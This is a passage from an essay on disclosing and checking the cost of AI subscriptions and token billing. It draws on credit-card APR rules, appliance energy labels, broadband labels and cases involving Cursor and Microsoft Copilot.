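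Several other assumptions prevent lenders from quoting flattering rates. If a lower rate applies for a limited time, the lender must use the highest rate for the whole duration. A card that charges nothing for six months and then 1.5 percent a month therefore has the same stated rate as one that charges 1.5 percent from the first day. If customers can draw money in several ways at different prices, the lender uses the highest charge for the most common way of drawing that type of credit.

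For AI services, the rule on temporary rates would sometimes overstate the cost. For OpenAI's Ultrafast option, the EU method would apply the higher rate due in March 2027 to the whole year, giving a total 14 percent above what a customer who started in December 2026 would pay. It would also have counted the price increase for Claude Sonnet 5 that Anthropic cancelled. The rule stops sellers from using a short discount to look cheap all year, but it also hides the saving from someone who needs the service for only two months.

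New York's rule for business credit lines, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 600.3* (2023), similarly has the lender assume that the business borrows its full limit at the start, draws nothing more and makes the minimum payments on time.

### The rate that Americans did not understand

American lenders calculate the APR on a credit card offer by multiplying the monthly rate by twelve. They don't have to assume a standard amount of borrowing because, as the CFPB's *Determination of annual percentage rate* explains, the calculation doesn't involve any particular charge or balance. The APR also doesn't include fees.

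Congress tried to fill that gap with another rate on the monthly statement, the effective APR, which remains today only as an option for home equity lines. It expressed the month's total finance charge as a yearly percentage of the balance, and it needed no assumptions about use because it was based on what the customer had done. If a customer took a $200 cash advance, owed it for the whole month at 2 percent, and paid a $10 fee, the finance charge was $14. The effective APR was therefore 84 percent, compared with an ordinary APR of 24 percent. If the customer still owed $200 the next month and took no new advance, the effective APR fell back to 24 percent.

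Lenders complained that the rate exaggerated the cost of borrowing. Consumer groups thought it gave a rough warning that repeating such a transaction was expensive, and feared that without it lenders would add fees that nobody noticed. According to the Federal Reserve Board's 2009 rule on credit card disclosures, both sides agreed that consumers did not understand the rate well.

In 2007 the Board, which then wrote Regulation Z, proposed either to explain the rate better or to drop it. Its consultants had shown people sample statements in small rounds of interviews, most with seven to nine participants. In the last round before the proposal, a majority understood a version called the "Fee-Inclusive APR", which had its own table. Three more rounds in 2008 did not repeat that success. Some participants mistook the figure for the penalty rate, and others for the rate after an introductory offer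 or the interest charged on fees.

The Board then commissioned a larger test, described in Macro International's *Design and Testing of Effective Truth in Lending Disclosures* (2008). In September 2008, interviewers in shopping malls in seven cities showed model statements to 1,022 people and asked what would happen to the fee-inclusive rate the following month if the customer took no more advances but still owed money. Only 6.8 percent knew that it would fall to the ordinary rate, while 39.3 percent said it would stay the same and 31.9 percent said they didn't know.

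The extra rate also made the ordinary one harder to find. When interviewers asked for the current APR on cash advances, 66.6 percent of people whose statement left out the fee-inclusive rate answered correctly, compared with 53.4 percent of those whose statement included it. This is stronger evidence against the fee-inclusive rate than the 6.8 percent, because next month's figure is hard to predict, and someone could get it wrong but still learn from the rate that cash advances are expensive.

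The Board dropped the requirement for credit cards because a shopper could not compare the effective APR on one card's statement with the ordinary APR in another card's advertisement. Even on the same card, one month's rate was a poor predictor of the next month's. The Board acknowledged that "sticker shock" might do some good and that the rate might discourage lenders from relying on fees. It instead required lenders to show total interest and total fees in dollars, for the month and for the year to date. The 2009 rule never took effect, because Congress passed a new credit card law that year. The Federal Reserve Board (2010) withdrew the rule and moved its requirements, with revisions, into a replacement.

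An AI bill that showed the customer's cost per task would have the same fault. Someone on a $20 monthly plan who completes 10 tasks in one month and 200 in the next pays $2 per task in the first month and 10 cents in the second, although the offer is the same. Monthly and yearly totals would be more useful on a bill, but comparing offers in advance requires some assumption about use.

### Estimating one customer's use

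California and New York require an estimated APR for each business that uses sales-based financing. In these deals, a funder gives a business money and takes a share of its sales until the funder has collected a larger, fixed sum. Both sides know the cost in dollars from the start, but the APR depends on how quickly the sales come in.

Suppose a café receives $10,000 and must repay $12,000 by paying 10 percent of its sales each month. If it sells $20,000 a month, it finishes in six months, and the US APR is 65.7 percent. If it sells $12,000 a month, it finishes in ten months, and the APR is 41.5 percent. The cost is $2,000 in both cases. A funder that wants to show a low APR therefore has a reason to assume low sales, and the two states limit how it can estimate them.

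In the simpler method, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Estimates*, the funder averages the business's past monthly sales over a period of four to twelve months. It must fix the length of the period in advance, for all its deals or by industry or size of financing, and record the choice in writing, so it can't pick whichever period gives each customer the lowest rate. The funder may leave out a month of unusually low sales if the cause, such as a natural disaster, is unlikely to recur, but it can't leave out an unusually good month. Leaving out a bad month can only raise the stated APR, because higher sales mean a higher APR.

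New York's method, set out in *Disclosure Requirements for Certain Providers of Commercial Financing Transactions* (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, 2023), is almost the same. It also lets a funder use the best months of the past year instead of the most recent ones, which again makes the rate look higher.

A funder in either state can make its own forecast from the best information reasonably available to it, but it must then check its forecasts against results. Under the California Code of Regulations, the funder calculates the actual APR of every deal that customers have finished paying off, subtracts the APR it disclosed, and divides the difference by the disclosed APR. If it told the café 41.5 percent and the actual rate was 65.7 percent, the result, called the APR spread, is 58 percent. The funder takes the median spread of all the deals in the audit and then averages the medians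 of its recent audits, giving more weight to audits with more deals. The average may not exceed 15 percent over three audits, 10 percent over five or 5 percent over seven. A funder that exceeds any of these limits may not use its own forecasts for two years, unless the historical method would have been less accurate.

New York uses the same limits but requires an audit only once a year, while California normally requires one every four months. A funder can therefore fail the three-audit test after a year in California, but not until its third year in New York. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Reporting* also requires funders that use their own forecasts to send the state their estimated and actual rates by 30 April each year, in a statement they affirm under penalties of perjury. If the state's financial regulator finds the gap between the two rates unacceptable, it can order a funder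 back to the historical method, under the statute in New York State Senate's *Sales-based financing disclosure requirements* (2022).

The audit is fairly lenient. Because it uses the median, a funder can be badly wrong about almost half its customers and still pass. Only understated rates count against the funder, which seems right if the aim is to protect borrowers. The audit also leaves out deals that ended in legal action or whose terms the funder changed. Still, the design addresses a problem that any AI rule would have: letting a company use what it knows about its customers without letting it choose whatever figure it likes.

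An honest funder's forecast can still be wrong, so the California Code of Regulations requires funders to state the monthly income they assumed and warn that the actual rate may vary. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Small Business Finance Association v. Mohseni* (2025), which does not bind later courts, suggests that this is enough. A trade association of funders argued that the estimates differed significantly from real costs. The judges replied that the disclosures were clearly labelled as estimates, and that the association had no evidence that they misled or confused customers.

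A personal estimate comes late because the funder must first see the business's sales. The Responsible Business Lending Coalition (RBLC, 2019) complained that under an early draft of California's rules, a business owner might not see the rate until about to sign, too late to shop around. A figure for a standard workload can appear on a price list before the customer has spoken to anyone.

For AI services, the historical method would suit renewals best, because the seller has a year of the customer's billing records and could state what the same work would have cost on each of its plans. A seller has no such records for a new customer, including one considering a switch from a rival.

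### The yearly cost on an appliance label

Labels on American appliances already state a cost that assumes a standard amount of use. Under the Federal Trade Commission's labelling rule, manufacturers attach a yellow EnergyGuide label to products such as refrigerators and dishwashers. The label gives the estimated yearly energy cost, the energy use or efficiency rating, and the range for similar models, according to the Federal Register's *Energy Labeling Rule* (2024).

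The manufacturer measures the appliance's energy use in a laboratory test that the Department of Energy prescribes, scales it up to a typical year and multiplies the result by a national average energy price. *Unplugged*, an older article by the environmental law group Earthjustice, lists the typical year as 215 loads for a dishwasher, 392 loads for a washing machine and 750 hours for a room air conditioner. A dishwasher label on the Lowe's website is based on four loads a week and electricity at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the machine uses 250 kilowatt-hours a year on that basis, the label shows a yearly cost of $35.

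Few households will pay exactly that. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells shoppers that the figure is only an estimate based on typical use. In a 2008 leaflet, it advised buyers to get a better estimate by multiplying the energy use on the label by the rate on their own electricity bill. They can do this because the label shows energy use as well as cost.

The assumed number of loads does almost no harm on this label. Each machine's energy cost is proportional to use, so a household that runs its dishwasher twice a week would pay half the stated cost whichever model it bought, and the ranking of models is the same for everyone. The ranking holds for everyone only because the label leaves out the purchase price. If the price were included, a cheap machine with high running costs would be the better buy for a household that seldom ran it. The cost of an AI plan has to include the monthly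 fee, so the ranking of AI offers does depend on use.

### A formula for AI services

For a standard workload of n tasks a month, the formula would be

Annual-equivalent cost = J + Σ [Fₘ + pₘ × max(0, n − aₘ)]

where the sum covers the twelve months, m = 1 to 12. The symbols are these:

- Fₘ is the fixed fee in month m.
- aₘ is the number of tasks that the fee covers.
- pₘ is the price of each further task.
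- J is any other compulsory charge in the year, such as a set-up fee or, for households, tax.

The term max(0, n − aₘ) is the number of tasks beyond the allowance. It is zero rather than negative when the customer uses less than the allowance, because sellers seldom refund unused work. Writing the terms month by month lets the total include any price change the seller has already committed to.

Most sellers don't charge by the task, so they would have to calculate p. If a task uses on average q₁ units of one billed item at price r₁, q₂ units of another at price r₂, and so on, then

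p = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

The items would be input tokens, cached tokens, output tokens, searches and the other charges that count towards the total. The seller would run a fixed set of tasks at a stated effort setting and average the quantities used, including those used in failed attempts. To find the allowance, it would run the same tasks until it reached the plan's limit. Buyers could then compare a cap on messages with half of a weekly limit.

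### Four offers at three levels of use

The four offers below are invented. Seller A charges $20 a month, which covers 200 tasks, and 8 cents for each further task. Seller B has no monthly fee and charges $10 per million tokens. Its model uses 10,000 tokens per task, so a task costs 10 cents. Seller C charges $60 for 1,000 tasks and 5 cents for each one after that. Seller D charges $5 per million tokens, but its model uses 32,000 tokens per task, so a task costs 16 cents.

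| Annual-equivalent cost | 50 tasks a month | 300 tasks a month | 1,500 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $240 | $336 | $1,488 |
| B | $60 | $360 | $1,800 |
| C | $720 | $720 | $1,020 |
| D | $96 | $576 | $2,880 |

For example, at 300 tasks a month, A charges $20 plus 100 × $0.08, or $28 a month and $336 a year. B is cheapest for the light user, A for the middle user and C for the heavy user. D always costs 60 percent more than B, although a buyer who looked only at token prices would think D cost half as much.

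B is cheapest below 200 tasks a month, A between 200 and 700, and C above 700. If a rule required only the figure for 300 tasks, A would look cheapest to everyone. The light user who followed that figure would pay $240 instead of $60, and the heavy user would overpay by $468 a year.

Buyers can still make mistakes with three figures, but smaller ones. Suppose each buyer looks at the column nearest to their own use and picks the cheapest offer in it. Someone with 175 tasks or slightly more would choose A and pay about $30 a year more than with B. The worst case is a buyer with just under 900 tasks, who would choose A and pay about $190 more than with C.

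The EU's assumption that the customer uses everything available would not work here. At full use of the allowance, A costs 10 cents a task and C costs 6 cents, so C would look cheaper. But a customer with 50 tasks a month pays $1.20 a task on C. Assuming full use divides the fixed fee by the largest possible number of tasks, which favours large plans.

The workload must also describe how use varies between months. If a customer alternates between 100 tasks and 500, the average is still 300, but A's yearly cost rises to $384 because the unused allowance from a quiet month does not carry over to a busy one. B still costs $360 and becomes cheaper. Weekly limits would strengthen this effect. An even workload is easier to calculate, but it makes plans with allowances look cheaper, so a realistic workload would need both busy and quiet months.

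Some plans stop when the customer reaches the limit. The formula can't give a cost for usage above that limit, since there is no price for the next task. The seller could state the cost of its cheapest plan that would cover the workload, or say that the plan cannot cover it. If the service stops at 200 tasks a month, the seller should not be able to state a cost of $240 a year for 300 tasks a month.

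### Who chooses the workloads

If the sellers in the example could choose their own workloads, A could choose 300 tasks, B 50 and C 1,500, and each could truthfully advertise itself as the cheapest. Someone else therefore has to choose the workload. For appliances, the Department of Energy writes the tests, the FTC decides what goes on the label, and manufacturers run the tests themselves without FTC approval of each label. An AI rule could divide the work the same way, with a technical body choosing the tasks and a consumer regulator deciding what sellers must publish.

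Setting the levels of use would require data that only sellers have. The figures of 50, 300 and 1,500 tasks are illustrations, and there is no evidence that real customers cluster around them. A regulator could require large sellers to report how many tasks their customers complete each month, and set the levels so that each is close to the use of a substantial share of customers. The regulator would also need separate workloads for different kinds of work, because few customers' use would resemble an average of chat requests and long programming tasks.

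Adding more workloads would make the figures fit more buyers but also make them harder to read. Three levels of use for each of three kinds of work would give nine figures per plan. Sellers could publish all nine online and show one or two beside each offer, depending on whom the plan is for.

### How often to change them

The costs on appliance labels become outdated when the assumptions behind them are slow to change. The FTC updates the cost ranges every five years and will next do so in 2027. The Lowe's label uses an electricity price of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the Department of Energy's average rose to 17.22 cents on 27 April 2026, according to PRIA's *DOE Updates Home Energy Costs for Appliance Labels Again*, a summary by a policy-tracking service. At the new price, the dishwasher with a $35 label would cost about $43 to run. The error hardly affects the choice between two dishwashers,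 since both use the same kind of energy at the same price, but it misleads anyone drawing up a budget.

Five years would be much too long for AI, given how quickly Anthropic's average for Claude Code users rose. A team relying on an out-of-date workload might also choose a plan that was too small.

A drawback of frequent revision is that figures for the old and new workloads are not comparable. All sellers would have to switch on the same day and label each figure with the date of its workload. A yearly revision seems a reasonable compromise, provided that sellers recalculate sooner when their own prices or default models change. Running the tasks again would not be expensive for a large company. At the $3.26 per task that GPT-6 Astra cost in Artificial Analysis's September index, 300 tasks would cost about $980. A small company that resells a dozen models at several settings would notice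 the expense more, and might reasonably rely on the developers' figures for token use.

The range of competing offers would go out of date fastest. When a new appliance falls outside the range on the label, the manufacturer must leave it off the scale and state that its cost was not available when the range was published. New AI models arrive every few weeks, so that statement would appear on a large share of offers. A public website that recalculated the range whenever a seller filed a new figure would work better than a printed scale.

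### Designing a plan around the test

Once sellers know the workloads, they can design prices that look good at those workloads. Suppose seller E charges $20 a month for 300 tasks and 25 cents for each further task. At the middle workload, E costs $240 a year, less than A's $336. But a customer with 400 tasks a month would pay $540 a year on E and $432 on A.

A rule could remove most of the advantage by testing a range around each level. If sellers had to average their yearly cost at 200, 300 and 400 tasks, E's figure would be $340 and A's $336. Stating the price of the next task beside the yearly cost would also help, since buyers could see that E charges three times as much for it as A does.

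Sellers can also tune the product itself. If they know the test tasks in advance, they can adjust the model or its software to use fewer tokens on those tasks. Customers would benefit if they saw the same savings in their own work, but a seller could also send anything that resembled a test task to a cheaper model. The appliance tests are public, and AI sellers would also need public examples to estimate their figures before launching a product. The official figure could then come from new tasks of the same kinds, which the technical body would keep secret until the test.

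Sellers could also exploit the length of the assumed period. The EU calculation assumes that the borrower repays everything within twelve months, so the rate would seem to exclude a fee first due in the thirteenth month. An AI seller could likewise charge a low fee for the first year and set a much higher one in the contract for later years. Requiring a second-year figure whenever the contract already fixes a later increase would prevent this.

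Secret tasks and second-year figures would still leave the seller's real customers out of the calculation. To include them, a seller could make a comparison modeled on California's audit, between its stated cost per task and the average its customers paid for similar work. If it had stated 10 cents and they paid 12, the spread would be 20 percent. A seller whose spread repeatedly exceeded 15 percent could lose the right to run the tests itself.

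## Terms that a single figure leaves out

Two AI plans can have the same yearly cost and still differ in value. One seller may be free to halve the allowance next month or switch customers to a weaker model, while the other has fixed the allowance and the model for a year. An audit of past bills would find no error in either figure. Loans differ in similar ways, and credit law has always required lenders to state other terms beside the rate. It also limits what credit card issuers can do after a customer has signed up.

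### The table on a card application

In 1988 Congress required card issuers to disclose the APR and certain other terms in their mailed offers and applications, according to a 2000 rulemaking notice from the Federal Reserve Board. These terms appear in a table often called the Schumer box, after Charles Schumer, who campaigned for it as a congressman.

Card issuers have little freedom in laying out the disclosure table. CFPB's *§ 1026.60 Credit and charge card applications and solicitations* requires the APR for purchases to be in at least 16-point type. Other rows give the penalty rate and what triggers it, annual and transaction fees, and the grace period, which is the time a customer has to pay for purchases without owing interest. An issuer can leave out rows that don't apply to its card, but if there is no grace period, it must say so.

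Several of the rules keep issuers from making a card's terms look better than they are. An issuer that charges a $10 monthly fee has to show the annual total of $120 in bold and the $10 in ordinary type. An issuer that lists an introductory rate has to state next to it how long the rate lasts and what rate follows. If the rate depends on the applicant's credit record, the issuer can print the full range but not just the lowest rate. It also can't list 0 percent in the table for a promotion if the customer might end up owing interest.

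The table may contain only the items on the official list, so an issuer can't add marketing or fees for optional extras such as travel insurance. Applicants have to look elsewhere for any unusual terms. The rule also doesn't ensure that they read the table. An online issuer can put it behind a link that applicants cannot bypass, but doesn't have to make them scroll to the end.

The EU's standard form serves the same purpose for a wider range of loans. Under the 2023 directive, its first page gives the main facts about the loan, including the amount, the duration, the borrowing rate, the APR and the total the consumer will pay. It also covers the instalments, the cost of paying late, and the rights to withdraw and to repay early. A borrower who sees only the APR would not know about those two rights, which determine what it costs to end the loan early.

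### Changing the terms later

A table describes an offer on the day the customer sees it, but the terms can change later. Section 1026.9 of Regulation Z requires American card issuers to give 45 days' written notice before they raise certain rates and fees. Cardholders can reject some changes, such as a new fee, although the issuer may then close the account to new purchases.

Notice of a rate increase would not help customers much if the higher rate applied to money they had already borrowed and could not repay at once. The credit card law of 2009 therefore restricted the increases themselves. CFPB's *§ 1026.55 Limitations on increasing annual percentage rates, fees, and charges* generally bans increases, even if the issuer disclosed in advance when they would occur, and then lists exceptions.

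One of the official examples concerns a customer who opens an account on 1 January and soon spends $2,000. The card's variable rate is an index plus 8 percentage points. On 16 November the issuer gives notice that the margin will rise to 12 points on 1 January. It can apply the new margin to purchases made in the new year, but the $2,000 stays at the old one. If the customer took another year to repay it, the extra 4 points would have cost up to $80. A $100 purchase on 15 December also keeps the old margin, because the issuer can't raise the margin on anything bought in the first year.

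The exceptions cover increases that the customer could have expected or brought about. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Six exceptions to rule §226.55(b)* lists increases after a temporary rate that lasted at least six months, if the issuer disclosed the rate that would follow, and increases in a variable rate that follows a public index outside the issuer's control. An issuer can also raise the rate on an existing balance if a payment is more than 60 days late. The issuer may lower a rate at any time.

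### Consent and public contracts

Under section 1026.56, an issuer can't charge a fee for going over the credit limit unless the customer has agreed beforehand. If the customer hasn't agreed, the issuer can decline the purchase or approve it without a fee. According to the eCFR, the issuer may explain the fee orally but has to confirm the customer's consent in writing, and the customer can withdraw consent at any time.

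Section 1026.58 requires card issuers with at least 10,000 open accounts to post their agreements online and send them to the CFPB, which keeps a public database. Few shoppers read these contracts, so the database is more useful to journalists, researchers and regulators, who can check whether an issuer's contract matches its advertising and see how the contract has changed.

The rules on the card table, the EU form, the 45-day notice and the database only require lenders to provide information. The over-limit rule requires the customer's agreement, and section 1026.55 forbids some increases even if the customer has been told about them.

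### A label for a metered service

American broadband is priced more like AI services than credit is, because many internet plans combine a monthly fee with a data allowance and a charge for going over it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a standard label for these plans in 2022, as Congress had instructed, and large providers had to display it from April 2024. The label lists the monthly price, whether that price is introductory and what it will become, one-off and early termination fees, typical speeds, the data included, and the charge for additional data. In October 2025 the FCC proposed dropping some of the requirements, including the itemised list of state and local government fees that providers pass on to customers.

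Unlike an appliance label, the broadband label doesn't convert the charges into a yearly cost, but buyers can work out their own costs. If a plan costs $60 a month for 1,200 gigabytes and $10 for each further 50 gigabytes, a household that uses 1,400 gigabytes pays $100 a month. This calculation works because a gigabyte is the same amount of data from any company. AI sellers have no such unit, so a similar label for AI services would work only if sellers stated the allowance in standard tasks.

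### The same price for less service

An AI subscription can become worse value while its price stays the same. Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, used to include 500 fast requests a month to advanced models in its $20 Pro plan, followed by unlimited slower ones. On 16 June 2025 it replaced the 500 requests with $20 worth of use at the models' token prices. Some customers used that up in a few prompts. Others had set no spending limit and didn't realise that the company would charge them for further use. On 4 July Cursor apologised for its poor communication and offered refunds for unexpected charges since the change.

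Cursor estimated that $20 covered about 225 typical requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or roughly 9 cents each. A customer who kept making 500 such requests a month would have paid about $44 a month, or $533 a year instead of $240. A yearly cost figure would have shown the increase if Cursor had recalculated it on the day its pricing changed. New customers could have used the figure to compare offers, but existing subscribers would also have needed notice, and there was a question of whether they had consented to the charges beyond $20.

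Sellers can also change limits that customers could never measure exactly. In July 2025 Anthropic announced new weekly limits for its Pro and Max subscribers, starting 28 August, and expected them to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. It gave a month's notice, more than Cursor gave but less than a card issuer must give. A limit defined as a multiple of another plan's limit is especially hard to hold a seller to, because the seller can change both at once.

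The seller may also change the model itself. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after complaints. Some of them preferred GPT-4o's conversational style, which no cost figure would reflect. A change in the default reasoning effort is harder to notice. Lowering the default would give customers on a flat plan less reasoning for the same fee, and raising it would increase bills for customers who pay by the token.

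Price increases affect existing balances most directly when customers have prepaid for credits. If Anthropic had gone ahead with its planned price increase for Sonnet 5, $100 of credit would have bought 33 million input tokens instead of 50 million, even if the customer had paid for the credit before the increase. Sellers that price their work in credits can also reduce what existing balances buy by charging more credits for each task.

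### A cheaper plan behind the cancel button

In October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia. The yearly price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft a year later. The ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel.

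The regulator's example is a subscriber whose plan was due to renew on 19 April 2025. Microsoft emailed the correct new price on 9 January and wrote again on 13 April. The first email came 100 days before renewal, more than twice the notice American card issuers have to give. The alleged fault is that neither email mentioned the cheaper plan, so Microsoft would have complied with a rule that required only an accurate price and early notice.

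At the yearly prices, the increase would have cost 2.7 million subscribers between $108 million and $135 million a year if all had renewed. Their loss would be smaller, because some presumably wanted Copilot.

Microsoft apologised on 6 November 2025, ten days after the regulator filed its case. Cyber Daily's *We're sorry* quotes the company as saying that "in hindsight" it could have been clearer about the plan without AI. Subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by the end of the year could get the price difference refunded. Bruce D (2025) reported being unable to switch in *I received an e-mail offering 365 Family Classic option but cannot switch*, a post on Microsoft's support forum that includes the text of the offer.

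Microsoft is defending the case. It admits that the emails and the original blog post did not mention the Classic plan, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) by the Australian law firm Maddocks. It argues that software subscribers expect changes, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to people about to leave. It also points out that the emails linked to information on managing a subscription, and that a support article and another blog post described the plan in January 2025. Maddocks thinks these arguments will be hard to sustain, because Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader. The court has not ruled, and the firm expects a trial by 2027.

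Other regulators are investigating the same price rise. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened its investigation in June, partly because Microsoft seems to have moved customers to the more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened one on 27 July and has made no finding (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026).

### Overage that is on from the start

Microsoft's plans for Copilot Business, the version of its assistant for firms with up to 300 seats, raise the question of consent. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) explains that the seat fee covers everyday work such as drafting and summarising, while long tasks by agents can use Copilot Credits, which Microsoft bills separately. Until now, a customer or reseller had to set up that billing, but Microsoft intends to switch it on by default for new subscriptions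 that firms buy through its resellers.

The default is not yet in force because Microsoft has postponed it twice. Microsoft told administrators about the change on 21 September 2026, in a notice reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026), and planned to begin on 2 November. It then moved the start to 1 December. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that on 4 November, after complaints from resellers, Microsoft announced a second delay, to some time between January and March 2027.

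Microsoft has also set a spending limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which customers can change. Heil's *Copilot Spending Policies* (2026) values this at about $40, so a firm with 100 users could owe up to $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year, on top of its seat fees. The firm pays only for what its staff use, and a $40 limit is much better than none, but nobody at the firm would have had to approve that amount. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026) reports that Microsoft's spending policies can also extend automatically to services it has not yet released, unless an administrator turns that setting off.

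Microsoft defends the default as convenient because customers could start using the agents without setting up billing separately. Stopping at a limit also has a drawback, because an agent that runs out of credit 40 steps into a 50-step task may leave the customer paying for most of the work without getting a usable result. A seller could avoid this by asking for consent at sign-up, letting the customer choose a spending limit, and allowing a task that is already running to finish.

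### A page of terms for an AI plan

The following table applies the credit rules to an AI plan, using seller A from the earlier comparison of four invented offers. The yearly costs for 300 and 1,500 tasks assume that the buyer has turned overage on.

| Term | Seller A's entry | Credit rule it copies | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $240 for 50 tasks a month, $336 for 300, $1,488 for 1,500 | Purchase APR in large type (§ 1026.60) | Disclosure |
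| Promotional price | None | Introductory rate, its length and the rate that follows (§ 1026.60) | Disclosure |
| Allowance | 200 standard tasks a month | Amount of credit (EU form) | Disclosure |
| Model and effort | Named model, medium effort | Notice of changed terms (§ 1026.9) | Disclosure |
| Unused tasks or credits | Expire at the end of each month | Grace period, stated even if there is none (§ 1026.60) | Disclosure |
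| Use beyond the allowance | 8 cents a task, off until the buyer turns it on and sets a limit | Over-limit fees (§ 1026.56) | Consent |
| Changes to price, allowance, model or effort | 45 days' notice | Notice of changed terms (§ 1026.9) | Disclosure |
| Months and credits already paid for | Old price and allowance apply | Existing balances (§ 1026.55) | Prohibition |
| Renewal | Monthly at $20, no cheaper plan available | Notice before a card with an annual fee renews (§ 1026.9) | Disclosure |
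| Full terms | Link to current and past versions | Public agreements (§ 1026.58) | Disclosure |

Some rows copy card law only loosely. Card issuers don't have to tell customers about their cheaper cards before renewal, and the renewal row adds a notice of cheaper options because of the Microsoft 365 case. Card law also has no close equivalent for the model and effort, and the nearest is the 45-day notice rule.

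The prohibition would be the most contentious line. Sellers would say they can't guarantee a year's allowance when the cost of running their models keeps changing, and some might charge more for annual plans to cover the risk. But the rule would apply only to periods and credits that customers had already paid for. A seller that wanted more freedom could sell by the month, and any seller could lower its prices at any time, as card issuers can.

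The ban should not extend to models. Keeping an old model running for a few customers takes computing capacity that the seller could use for newer models, and most customers are probably glad to get a better model at the same price. A right to cancel for a partial refund would be fairer. If a seller replaced the model halfway through a $200 annual plan, a customer who disliked the new one could cancel and get $100 back. The seller would then have a reason to make the replacement at least as good, and regulators would not have to decide whether it was.

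## Checking that the stated cost is true

An AI seller could fill in every row of such a page and still get the figures wrong, by accident or on purpose. So could a lender, but a loan is easy to check. A borrower or regulator with the contract can repeat the calculation on a spreadsheet and should get the same rate. An AI service is harder to check because the cost of a task varies from run to run, so two tests done in good faith give different results. The seller also measures the usage it bills for, often without showing customers everything it counts.

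### How wrong an APR may be

The U.S. Congress set the margin of error in section 107 of the Truth in Lending Act. A stated APR is accurate if it is within one-eighth of a percentage point of the exact rate. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.14* gives the example of a credit line with an exact rate of 14.33333 percent. The lender may state the rate as 14.33, 14.3 or 14¼ percent, but not as 14.2 or 14 percent. On the earlier $1,000 loan with a finance charge of $100, an eighth of a point is worth about 70 cents.

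The regulator may allow a larger error where payments are irregular. It may also authorise rate tables that are off by up to 8 percent of the rate, or 1.44 percentage points on an 18 percent loan.

A lender isn't liable for a wrong APR caused by a faulty calculation tool if it used the tool in good faith and took reasonable steps beforehand to check the tool and its instructions. The protection doesn't cover errors that the lender made by entering data wrongly or misapplying the law. An AI reseller that relied in good faith on a developer's figures for token use could reasonably get the same protection if it had taken similar steps to check them.

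### Who enforces the rule

Which agency is responsible depends on the type of lender. Federal bank regulators oversee banks, the National Credit Union Administration oversees credit unions, and the Department of Transportation has a role for airlines. The CFPB can act against any lender that the Act covers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against most of those without a specialist regulator.

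An agency that finds an understated rate can order the lender to adjust the borrower's account, so that the borrower pays no more than the lender disclosed. If a lender stated a finance charge of $70 and collected $100, it would have to return $30. The agency generally must order this if the lender made the error repeatedly, through gross negligence or with intent to mislead. A lender that finds its own mistake can avoid an order by telling the borrower and correcting the account within 60 days.

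Borrowers can also sue, usually within a year. Under govinfo's *§ 1640. Civil liability*, a lender that breaks the rules owes the borrower's actual losses, court costs and a reasonable lawyer's fee. It may also owe a sum that doesn't depend on any loss. For a credit card, this is twice the finance charge, with a minimum of $500 and a normal maximum of $5,000, so a cardholder who paid $40 in finance charges could receive $500. A lender can defend itself by proving that it made an honest error, such as a programming or printing mistake, despite having procedures to prevent it, but misreading the law doesn't count as such an error.

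In class actions, the law caps the further sum at $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Legislators should be wary of copying that cap for AI services. The Australian case against Microsoft involved 2.7 million subscribers, and $1 million split among that many people is 37 cents each.

### A meter the customer cannot read

In the United States, state and local inspectors check petrol pumps by drawing fuel, typically five gallons, into a calibrated can and comparing the amount with the pump's reading. The rules allow a pump in regular use to be off by up to six cubic inches on a five-gallon test, or about half of 1 percent. Inspectors check shop scales with weights of known mass. These checks work because inspectors bring their own measuring equipment, and because anyone can measure petrol or potatoes again after the sale.

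Customers can check only part of an AI bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. The record lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 are hidden reasoning tokens. The customer could count the 326 tokens of the answer but had to rely on OpenAI's count for the other 89 percent.

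Even recounting the visible text can't settle a small dispute, because identical answers can have different token counts. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* reports differences of up to 15 percent in German on the official services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such differences can arise without dishonesty. They are more common in some other languages, such as Turkish and Swahili, where at least 7 percent of prompts led a small OpenAI model to give identical answers at different prices.

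The paper proposes restricting models to one standard way of splitting each text into tokens, which had little effect on speed or quality in its experiments. A rule could instead leave the models unchanged and require sellers to bill visible text by its standard split. Customers could then check that part of the bill to the exact token.

Wang and colleagues trained small models to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer alone. One version came within 33 percent of the true length for 88 percent of general questions but only 58 percent of programming questions. On programming questions, single estimates were off by 48 percent on average, but the total over many requests was off by only about 8 percent because the errors partly cancelled out. A method this rough might expose a seller that doubled its counts, but not one that added 5 percent. It also needs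 sample data from the seller to learn how long the seller's model usually reasons.

### What sellers could do and what they have done

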